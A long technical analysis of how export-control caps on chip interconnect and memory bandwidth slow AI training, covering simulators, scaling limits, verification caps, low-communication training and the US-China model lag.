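Using fewer experts also cuts traffic directly, and *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) lists it as an option. *LatentMoE* (2026) warns that this reduces the model's capacity and may lower its quality. Making the experts narrower carries the same risk and saves no traffic, because each token's data stays the same size. The remaining option is to send fewer activations for each token.

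The bandwidth cap may not have constrained DeepSeek's number of experts per token much. By DeepSeek's calculation, V3 could have used up to 13 instead of 8 with the same communication overhead. The same calculation gives a limit of about 30 for an H100, but the Ling team's best range is below both limits.

Restricted routing could make the model learn less from each token. The Ling team uses the same kind of limit, dividing experts into eight groups and restricting each token to four of them, and reports no loss of performance. Zhao and colleagues tested their routing mainly on small models because full-scale comparisons would have been too expensive, so they could have missed a small loss at full size. DeepSeek removed the server limit in V4. The limit may have had a drawback worth avoiding, or better overlap may simply have made it unnecessary.

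Even a small drop in model quality would matter when the penalty is small. If the capped chip takes 10% longer per token and its model needs 3% more tokens to reach the same loss, the total penalty is 13%.

FP8 raises the same concern. For Ling-1T, the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result over 900 billion tokens, with an average difference of about 0.1%. Even differences this small can matter, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If doubling the compute lowered the loss by 3%, a 0.25% difference would be equivalent to about 6% of the compute. Laboratories with full chips also use FP8, so this difference counts towards the penalty only if the cap leads a laboratory to use lower precision than it otherwise would.

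## Simulating larger clusters and tighter caps

Nobody has published a training run on 16,000 H800s or slowed a large cluster's network a thousandfold to measure the effect. Engineers estimate such cases with a simulator, a program that calculates how long a training step would take on a cluster they don't have.

### How a simulator works

A simulator needs a description of the model, the cluster and the plan for splitting the work. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides simulation into five stages. The simulator cuts the model into pieces according to the plan, assigns the pieces to chips, lists the calculations and transfers in order, estimates the time for each, and adds up the times while allowing for overlap. To find the fastest plan, it repeats this for many plans and drops those that don't fit in memory.

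The tools differ mainly in where they get their times. Calculon, an analytic model, calculates them from the chip's specifications, much like the hand formula for step time. vTrain uses times measured on a real chip for each kind of calculation, and arranges them in a graph that shows which calculations must finish before others can start. ASTRA-sim and SimAI can simulate the network in more detail, down to individual packets.

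Simple models are faster. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Calculon took 1.8 milliseconds per plan and vTrain took 25, so a million plans would take half an hour with Calculon and seven hours with vTrain.

The search matters for estimating a penalty because the best plan depends on the chip. Dong and colleagues timed two small models on eight Nvidia V100s and eight Huawei Ascend chips. For the larger model, the Ascends' fastest plan ran 6.9% slower on the V100s than the V100s' own fastest plan. A simulator that searches separately for each link speed therefore gives a partly adapted penalty. The adaptation is only partial because the search can select new software, such as DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule, only if the simulator's developers have added it.

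MoE models need an extra assumption because their traffic depends on the routing. Li and colleagues found that the four all-to-alls in a layer are either identical or mirror images, with senders and receivers swapped. A simulator can therefore work out the other three from the first, but its user still has to measure or guess the first.

### How accurate the predictions are

Recent simulators usually predict step times to within 10%. *Echo* (2024) reports an average error of 8% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 96 H800s, about a third that of earlier simulators. ByteDance's simulator, described in *Charon* (2026), has a lower error on much larger clusters. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) describes an emulator, which runs the training software on a small number of real GPUs and imitates the rest of the cluster.

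| Tool | Test | Error in step time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculon | 1.8-billion-parameter model, Ascend chips | 8.9% |
| vTrain | Same runs | 1.9% |
| *Echo* | 175-billion-parameter model, 96 H800s | 8% |
| *Charon* | Several models and chips, including the H800 | Under 5.4% |
| *Charon* | Nearly 10,000 GPUs | Under 3.8% |
| Emulator | MoE models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 0.6% |

The first two rows, from Dong and colleagues, are the only ones that compare two tools on the same runs, and they cover just six runs. vTrain's accuracy also depended on the measurements it started from. On a slightly larger test set, its error was 2.1% with measurements from ten varied plans but 11.8% with measurements from six plans that covered only the extremes of tensor parallelism.

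An accurate step-time prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate penalty. Dong and colleagues also checked vTrain's prediction of exposed communication, on which the penalty depends. The error was 136% on a scale with a maximum of 200%, which means the prediction was about five times the actual value. vTrain had modeled transfers and calculations as running one after another, but many of the transfers overlapped with calculations.

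Suppose that exposed communication takes up 5% of a real step, but a simulator puts it at 26% and makes a compensating error elsewhere. The simulated step time would match the real one. But with transfers 2.25 times as long, as on the H800, the simulator would predict a penalty of 33% when the true penalty is 6%.

*Charon* provides a better check by listing measured and simulated times for each operation in an 8-billion-parameter model split eight ways. Transfers took 37% of the total time in both sets, so if transfers did not overlap with computation, either set would give a penalty of about 37% for halving the link's speed.

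Errors in estimating memory can distort the penalty too. Calculon rejected 7 of 20 plans that did fit on the chips, overestimating the memory needed by 13–29 GiB in several cases. Plans that avoid tensor parallelism tend to need more memory, so a simulator that overestimates memory may discard the plans best suited to a slow link.

Most of these tests also run each job on its own network. *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of up to 74% in average completion time when simulators ignored or crudely approximated how jobs on a shared cluster compete for the network.

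### What happens when the simulated links change

*Rail-only* (2023) varies both kinds of link for a trillion-parameter model. The penalties below are calculated by treating its reported improvements as cuts in step time.

| Bandwidth quadrupled | Chips joined by scale-up links | Cut in step time | Penalty for the slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up link, 300 to 1,200 GB/s | 8 | 8.0% | 9% |
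| Scale-up link, 300 to 1,200 GB/s | 256 | 13.3% | 15% |
| Network, 12.5 to 50 GB/s | 8 | 35.9% | 56% |
| Network, 12.5 to 50 GB/s | 256 | 8.0% | 9% |

With eight chips per server, the network matters far more than the scale-up link. The 56% is within the 30–140% range that the TRANSIT experiments measured for the same change in network speed. When scale-up links join 256 chips, they carry most of the traffic and matter more than the network.

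The number of chips a link can reach matters more in larger clusters. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) considers a 480-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per step. On about 8,000 GPUs, the size of the scale-up group makes little difference. On 32,000 GPUs, utilization is 87% with groups of 32 but 68% with groups of eight, a penalty of 28%. Each GPU has about 500 tokens per step in the larger cluster, compared with 2,000 in the smaller one, which leaves less computation to hide the transfers. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling and System Design Insights for Foundation Models* (2024) similarly finds that a trillion-parameter GPT model needs large scale-up groups only at large scale.

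However, cluster size alone does not reliably predict how sensitive training is to bandwidth cuts. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) replays recorded workloads at different network speeds. It finds that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs was highly sensitive to bandwidth cuts, while training xAI's Grok model on 4,096 GPUs was largely insensitive.

Results for memory bandwidth also depend on the model and the chip. *Comprehensive Performance Modeling* reports good performance with slower, higher-capacity memory, whereas Tithi and colleagues found large gains from faster memory when they simulated much faster chips.

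### How far training can scale

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph make the most extensive use of simulation here, to find how large a training run can get before data movement makes it inefficient. For a given amount of arithmetic, their program calculates the shape of the model and the batch size, tries every way of splitting the work, and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They call a run inefficient once utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

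With H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a dense model. Training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2,000 times fewer.

A larger run has to divide its work into smaller pieces. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law. A run with 100 times the arithmetic then has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the run needs ten times as many steps in the same three months, and each step involves ten times the arithmetic. It therefore needs 100 times as many chips, and each chip does only a tenth as much arithmetic per step.

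A larger batch would help, but only up to a point. Averaging over more text gives a more precise gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, the extra precision barely speeds up learning. How this size grows with the model is uncertain. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, it grows with the sixth root of total arithmetic, so a run with a million times as much arithmetic could use a batch only ten times as large.

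Small pieces are inefficient because, as a piece shrinks, the data a chip must move decreases more slowly than the arithmetic it does. By the paper's calculation, the share of each weight matrix held by a server with eight H100s must be at least 26,400 numbers on a side, or the network transfers take longer than the arithmetic. The server must also process at least 591 tokens at a time, or reading and writing memory takes longer than the arithmetic. At 2 × 10²⁸ operations, each step no longer has enough work to give every server a piece that large.

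Under this formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size and, if everything else stays fixed, with the fourth power of the network bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth would therefore cut the limit by a factor of 16. The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic rate is three times as high but its network is only twice as fast.

| Hardware | Limit, dense model (operations) | Limit, MoE model (operations) |
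|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, every chip joined at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both changes | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Above 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a developer can still train larger models by buying more chips and accepting lower utilization. This stops working at the latency limit, about 2 × 10³¹ operations, because some operations must run in sequence however many chips there are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, each taking at least 9 microseconds. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

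This limit does not depend on link bandwidth. It rises a hundredfold if the delays fall tenfold, and fourfold if the batch doubles. Doubling the number of training tokens per parameter halves the limit, because the model needs more steps.

Batch size is the largest uncertainty. If the critical batch size grows with the cube root of total training compute, as DeepSeek's researchers estimated, the efficient limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that growth rate optimistic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses a different estimate and gets 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

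### Checking the limits against real runs and newer chips

Later runs suggest that the baseline batch sizes are too small. For an MoE model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute and ratio of total to active parameters, the paper's formula gives a batch of about 27 million tokens, but DeepSeek used 63 million. If every batch could be larger by the same factor, the limit would be five to six times as high. However, DeepSeek may have exceeded the critical batch size, accepting some loss of learning efficiency to keep its chips busy.

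Real software loses efficiency long before it reaches the simulated limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months would need 2.6 million H100s even at their full rated speed. ByteDance's MFU fell by a seventh between 240 and 1,440 chips with a fixed batch, and the 68% utilization in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* is for 32,000 chips. The simulation leaves out hardware failures, assumes that experts share the load evenly, and uses a schedule with no pipeline idle time, so its limits are best read as upper bounds for a given batch size.

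Moving from the H100 to the GB200 would raise the limit about 13-fold, to roughly 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations, if each chip keeps a 50 GB/s network adapter and its memory speed rises in proportion to its arithmetic rate. By the paper's formula, the limit grows with the square of the number of chips that scale-up links join, so the GB200's groups of 72 would on their own raise it 81-fold. The GB200's arithmetic rate, about 2.5 times the H100's, offsets much of that gain.

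### H100 and H800 links at scale

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, describe a public version of the program that lets users enter their own chip. It counts bandwidth in both directions, so users enter the H800's link as 400 GB/s and a network adapter that carries 50 GB/s in each direction as 100 GB/s.

Their example is the GTX 580, a graphics card from around 2010 that researchers used to train the image-recognition model AlexNet. In the simulation, 16 million of these cards could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months at over 80% of peak utilization. Their links carried only 4 GB/s each way, but their arithmetic was also slow, so they performed only about 400 operations in the time it took to send a byte, compared with 2,200 for the H100 and 4,950 for the H800.

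The paper's formulas also give a test for a scale-up cap. Suppose tensor parallelism spans many servers, and each server divides its share of a matrix into equal squares, one per chip. The scale-up link then takes longer than the network only if its speed is less than √G times the network's speed per chip, where G is the number of chips in the server. For eight chips with 50 GB/s adapters, this threshold is 141 GB/s. The H800's 200 GB/s is above it, so if all transfers overlap with each other and with computation, the H800 trains as fast as the H100 at any scale.

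Without overlap, the H800 is slower, and the gap grows with the size of the run. The next table applies the same formulas to dense models with 100 layers and 4 million tokens per step, assuming arithmetic runs at peak speed. It leaves out the gradient exchange, which takes the same time on both chips.

| Operations in three months | Chips | Network time as share of arithmetic time | Link time as share of arithmetic time, H100 / H800 | Penalty, no overlap | Penalty, full overlap |
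|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 26,000 | About 0% | 7% / 16% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 260,000 | 38% | 13% / 28% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 million | 90% | 22% / 50% | 13% | 0% |

A hundredfold larger run raises the penalty by only five percentage points, because the network slows both chips equally.

The H800's cap would slow training more in a larger scale-up group. For 72 chips, √G times the network speed is 424 GB/s. The H100's 450 GB/s scale-up link is just above that, but the H800's 200 GB/s link is well below it and would become the bottleneck before the network did. A cap that barely slows training in eight-chip servers could slow it much more in a rack built like the GB200's.

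### Limits meant to prevent training

Some researchers have proposed caps far tighter than any export rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how a country could show that its data centres are running models rather than training large new ones. One option is to group chips into pods of about 128, with fast links inside each pod and almost none between pods. Inspectors and cameras could check the cables without seeing any code or data.

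The idea works because running a model between pods requires only text to move, while training requires gradients. Scher and Thiergart's calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 128 H100s per copy of the model:

1. The gradients take up about 810 GB, and each step took 6.2 seconds. Each pod must therefore send and receive 131 GB/s.
2. A pod running the trained model needs at most 85 KB/s for text, about 1.5 million times less.
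3. Newer training methods might cut the gradient traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB/s.
4. A limit about 100 times lower than that is 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, in each direction. It would make training some 100 times slower but still leave room for text.

The factor of 100 already accounts for a lot of adaptation. With ordinary training, exchanging one set of gradients at 1 Mbit/s would take 75 days instead of a few seconds. Loading the model into a pod would take just as long, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that briefly allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

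They present the figure as an illustration and list several weaknesses. The figure relies on rough guesses about key values and doesn't account for future training methods. Images and video need more bandwidth than text. A hidden radio link could bypass the limit, since a 5G connection of 500 Mbit/s might be enough for distributed training. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage to block signals. The limit would also have little effect if most of the computing in "training" went into generating text for the model to learn from, because each pod can do that alone. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way.

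Pods can also train together using pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers. The pods then exchange activations, which take less bandwidth than the gradients exchanged in data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 pods, each holding one section of a very deep model with 5,000 activations per token. At 1 Mbit/s, the pods would be able to send 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. They conclude that the compressed rate is about 2,000 times slower than Llama's 2.6 million tokens per second.

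That comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because their example model is 128 times as deep as Llama. If each of its layers needed as much arithmetic as one of Llama's, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second even with perfect links, so the cap itself would slow training about 16-fold. Training such a deep model would be a poor way around the cap, since even at full speed it would see only 160 billion tokens in three months, far too few to train it well. But the example shows that the slowdown depends on how much arithmetic a pod does for each byte it sends.

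### Training that synchronizes rarely

The 10,000-fold reduction in step 3 combines two techniques. One is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from researchers at Google DeepMind, each pod starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The pods then average their changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again from the updated model. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 100-fold. The other is to compress each update by sending only some of its numbers, at lower precision.

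Exchanging updates less often reduces traffic but can make training less effective. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be a worse update than they would have reached by staying in step. A fair test compares models trained with the same total arithmetic. According to Scher and Thiergart, DiLoCo matched ordinary training in its developers' test of a 150-million-parameter model, with exchanges every 500 steps. In a replication with 1.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training when exchanges came every 125 steps, and worse still when they came every 500. A similar method also looked promising at 7 billion parameters, but that test apparently didn't equalize the arithmetic.

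If doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3%, as assumed earlier, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 25% more compute to catch up. That extra compute is small compared with a tenfold slowdown for a developer with slow links, but it could exceed the whole bandwidth penalty for a developer with H800s and a normal network.

The evidence for compression is weaker. Scher and Thiergart cite a 117-fold reduction without loss of performance, but that result came from fine-tuning an existing model. They acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise, and none of the work they review combined them at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a cautious assumption for someone designing a limit, who would rather overestimate what a violator could do. Someone estimating the penalty for ordinary developers should assume a smaller saving.

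The table shows how much longer a 128-pod Llama run would take at various link speeds, assuming that transfers fully overlap with computation. No figure exceeds 128, because a developer can always train in a single pod without using the links, which takes 128 times as long.

| Bandwidth between pods, each way | Exchange every step | 10,000 times less traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 GB/s (50 GB/s per chip) | 1× | 1× |
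| 131 GB/s | 1× | 1× |
| 13 GB/s | 10× | 1× |
| 13 MB/s | 128× | 1× |
| 1.3 MB/s | 128× | 10× |
| 125 KB/s | 128× | 105× |

With a cap of 125 KB/s, all 128 pods together are barely faster than one pod alone, even with the most optimistic savings. A cap of 13 MB/s would stop ordinary training across pods, but it might not slow a developer who synchronizes rarely. Between those two caps, the effect depends almost entirely on software.

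These methods don't help with a slow scale-up link, because they reduce only the traffic between complete copies of a model and leave the tensor-parallel traffic within each copy unchanged.

### Where the penalty starts to rise steeply

In all of these cases, the penalty stays low as long as the transfers take less time than the computation available to hide them. Once they take longer, each further halving of the bandwidth roughly doubles the time. For gradient exchange between Llama's pods, the two times are equal at 131 GB/s per pod, or about 1 GB/s per chip, which is a fiftieth of a normal network adapter's speed.

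Tensor parallelism reaches this point much sooner. For the earlier example of a 16,384-wide layer split over eight H100-class chips, the turning point is 66 GB/s, a third of the H800's link speed. It rises to 131 GB/s at a width of 8,192 and 263 GB/s at 4,096, so an H800 is already too slow for the narrowest layer. The next table extends the calculation for the widest layer to tighter caps than the H800's. All penalties are relative to an H100 that splits the layer the same way.

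| Scale-up link, one way | Groups of 8, full overlap | Groups of 8, no overlap | Groups of 2, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB/s (H800) | 0% | 16% | 3% |
| 100 GB/s | 0% | 45% | 7% |
| 50 GB/s | 31% | 102% | 16% |
| 25 GB/s | 163% | 217% | 35% |

For wide models, the H800's cap is on the flat part of the penalty curve. If its link speed were halved again, the penalty would stay small with good overlap but nearly triple without it. At 50 GB/s, overlap alone would not be enough, and engineers would have to split each layer across fewer chips. Each chip would then hold four times as much of the layer, so the tightest cap they could tolerate depends on the chip's memory.

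## From lost efficiency to lost capability

Suppose a laboratory's chips take 16% longer to do the same work, which is the hand estimate for a wide layer on H800s without overlap. The laboratory can extend a 90-day run by two weeks to finish the same model, or it can stop on schedule with a model that has had less training. Estimating how much weaker that model will be requires converting speed to effective compute, compute to loss, and loss to benchmark results, and the uncertainty grows with each conversion.

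### From speed to loss

Effective compute is the arithmetic a run usefully performs, after losses in utilization. With the number of chips and the training time fixed, a penalty p leaves the capped cluster with

effective compute = full cluster's effective compute / (1 + p)

A 16% penalty therefore leaves the laboratory with 86% of the compute (1/1.16). This conversion is exact, so any error in the result comes from the penalty estimate. If the true penalty is between 10% and 20%, the laboratory has 83–91% of the compute.

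A scaling law then predicts the loss. In DeepMind's Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the loss L is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model trained with that much compute and 20 tokens per parameter would have 166 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and a predicted loss of 1.880. With 14% less compute, the parameters and tokens would each shrink by 7%, and the predicted loss would rise by 0.23% to 1.885. Halving the compute would raise the loss by 1.1%.

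The constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got values that put the increase at 0.16% instead of 0.23%. The law also describes dense models trained on DeepMind's own text, so it gives only a rough idea of what an MoE model would lose.

The earlier examples assumed that doubling the compute lowers loss by 3%, which suits runs of around 10²¹ operations. Loss changes more slowly with compute at the scale of DeepSeek-V3's run, where a 0.25% difference in loss corresponds to about 18% of the compute, rather than 6%. Small reductions in model quality from adaptations such as restricted routing or lower precision could therefore reduce training efficiency as much as the link cap itself.

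### From loss to benchmark results

No general formula turns loss into benchmark scores, because a small change in loss can matter a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another. A common way around this is to express the lost compute as a delay:

delay in years = ln(1 + p) / ln(g)

Here g is the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year, and the result is how long ordinary compute growth takes to make up the loss. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a 16% penalty equals 1.1 months and a doubled training time equals 5.2 months. At 4.5-fold growth, the middle of an older estimate, the figures would be 1.2 and 5.5 months.

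The delay can then be converted to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

| Penalty | Compute left | Rise in loss | Delay at fivefold growth (range for 6× to 4×) | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.15% | 0.7 months (0.6–0.8) | 0.8 |
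| 16% | 86% | 0.23% | 1.1 months (1.0–1.3) | 1.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.6% | 3.0 months (2.7–3.5) | 3.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.1% | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) | 6.0 |
| 125% | 44% | 1.3% | 6.0 months (5.4–7.0) | 7.1 |

The last row is the H800's theoretical maximum.

The points column is calculated as if all progress came from compute, although algorithms improve too. If better algorithms tripled the value of each operation every year, a 16% penalty would mean a delay of 0.7 months and a loss of 0.8 points. The rate of 14 points a year may also be out of date. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points on average. That implies a rate of about 24 points a year, which would raise the loss from a 16% penalty to 2.2 points.

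A penalty of 10% or 16% lowers a model's score by less than the uncertainty in that score. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. In Epoch AI's data, training compute is also a poor predictor of an individual model's score. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, yet the two scored 138.7 and 139.3. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 139.4 in April 2025 to 145.3 in July with no change in its estimated compute. By the table's conversion, a laboratory would lose about that many points if its training time doubled.

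### Buying more chips or training for longer

A laboratory can also make up for the penalty by buying 16% more chips. For a cluster like DeepSeek's, that means 2,376 H800s instead of 2,048. If the penalty applied to DeepSeek-V3, it would account for about $730,000 of the $5.3 million pre-training cost.

The laboratory would need more than 16% extra chips, because efficiency falls as a job spreads over more of them. If utilization fell with cluster size as it did in ByteDance's tests, the laboratory would need about 18% extra. This also works only if more chips are for sale.

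Training for longer needs no extra hardware, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run with a 16% penalty would finish 1.4 months late. Stopping on time would set the laboratory back by only 1.1 months of compute growth, so it would do better to accept a slightly weaker model. The two delays are equal for a run of about seven months, and for shorter runs it is better to keep training.

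### How far Chinese models trail American ones

If bandwidth caps were the main thing holding back Chinese laboratories, their models should trail by about a month. Most measurements show a much longer lag. Epoch AI's comparison, with data to December 2025, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Estimates from 2026 vary more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier and, in cybersecurity, a four-month-old model from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of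 2025.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, in a comparison of text responses. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

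The last column below reverses the delay formula to give the compute advantage that would produce each lag by itself, at fivefold growth.

| Comparison | Lag | Equivalent compute advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 2.6× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 2.9× |
| GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months | 2.2× |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months | 1.7× |
| Kimi K3, most favourable estimate | 2 weeks | 1.07× |
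| Warning of November 2026, upper end | 9 months | 3.3× |

A 16% penalty accounts for about a sixth of a seven-month lag. Even the H800's theoretical maximum penalty of 125% would account for only six months of it. The link cap also cannot explain the range of Epoch AI's estimates, since the longest and shortest lags differ by ten months. Recent Chinese models may not have incurred the H800's penalty at all, because laboratories have also trained on H20s, Huawei chips and unrestricted Nvidia chips.

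Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. Scores can be close because both models are near the maximum. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 98.6% and 100% on one set of mathematics problems. They scored 75% and 81% on a public software test, and 42% and 78% on CAISI's unpublished software test, which developers can't have trained on.

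### Other causes of the gap

The shortage of chips is probably a much larger handicap than slow links. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimates that China's own memory output in 2026 is enough for about 600,000 H100-class chips. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100s. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks before the 2024 controls, which AI Frontiers estimates would supply 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The consultant Paul Triolo says in Egypt Independent that the problem for Chinese developers is volume. The newspaper also reports that Beijing had yet to clear imports of the H200.

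The chips available also differ in speed by far more than 16%. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that recent changes to the export rules could narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. With equal numbers of chips, even a 3.54-fold gap would amount to more than nine months of growth in compute.

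Funding also limits how many chips a laboratory can obtain. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories, especially startups, to limited capital as well as export controls.

Some Chinese models may owe part of their performance to rented or smuggled chips that have no bandwidth cap. Gupta and colleagues describe resellers who buy surplus stock or order through companies outside China, and developers who rent export-restricted chips from cloud services. They also note that Tencent's publications mention experiments on A100s and H100s. If a laboratory trained on such chips, its results could not be used to measure the effect of a bandwidth cap. The amount of this hardware is unknown, so no one can subtract its effect from the measured lag.

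In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. One researcher estimates that these exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens, at least 23 times the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek-R1 is thought to have used for fine-tuning on worked examples. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is widely accepted in the industry.

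Distillation shortens the lag, so it can hide the effect of weak hardware. If it had saved Chinese developers four months, for example, the other causes would have to explain a lag of eleven months rather than seven. No one has measured the time saved because, as CNAS explains, a clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do best on science and coding tests, but this could result from distillation or from a decision to focus on commercially useful skills, so benchmark scores don't show how much distillation helped.

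Better data and algorithms can also outweigh a bandwidth penalty, as the jump in Qwen3's score shows. But Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American laboratories with more chips can adopt them. A good algorithm therefore raises a Chinese model's score but may not reduce its lag behind American models for long.

### Where memory caps do more harm

Pre-training speed is a reasonable guide to the effect of slow links, but it can badly understate the effect of slow memory. Generating text depends much more on memory bandwidth than pre-training does, and laboratories do a lot of it during reinforcement learning and when serving customers.

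Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory with unrestricted chips spends 40% of its chip time on pre-training and 60% on generating text. Memory bandwidth limits 10% of the pre-training time and 80% of the generation time. Halving the bandwidth therefore makes pre-training take 10% longer and generation 80% longer, so the whole workload takes 52% longer (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80%). This delays the laboratory's progress by 3.1 months, whereas measuring pre-training alone would suggest a delay of only 0.7 months.

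The H20 trains far more slowly than an H800 but generates text almost as fast. A laboratory that shifts work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, therefore gets more out of H20s and less out of chips with slow memory.

Experiments are another reason to look beyond the final training run. Engineers may spend months tuning the software for a large model, but they can't do that for every week-long test of a new idea, so some experiments will run closer to the unadapted penalty. Small experiments that fit on a single chip may avoid the penalty from slow links between chips, but slow memory will still affect them.

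Distillation helps most with generating answers, the work that slow memory delays. CNAS notes that Chinese developers save their own computing power by generating training data on American servers. Each answer they collect that way is one their own chips don't have to generate.

Memory bandwidth is likely to matter more over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can perform per byte of memory traffic doubles roughly every two and a half years, so more calculations become limited by memory bandwidth.

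Chipmakers short of memory can also choose between making fewer chips with more memory and more chips with less. Suppose a maker halves the number of memory stacks on each chip and builds twice as many chips. If 20% of a training step is memory-limited, each chip takes 20% longer, but the fleet still trains 1.67 times as fast. If text generation is 80% memory-limited, the fleet would generate text only 1.11 times as fast. These estimates ignore the halved memory capacity and assume the maker has enough processors.

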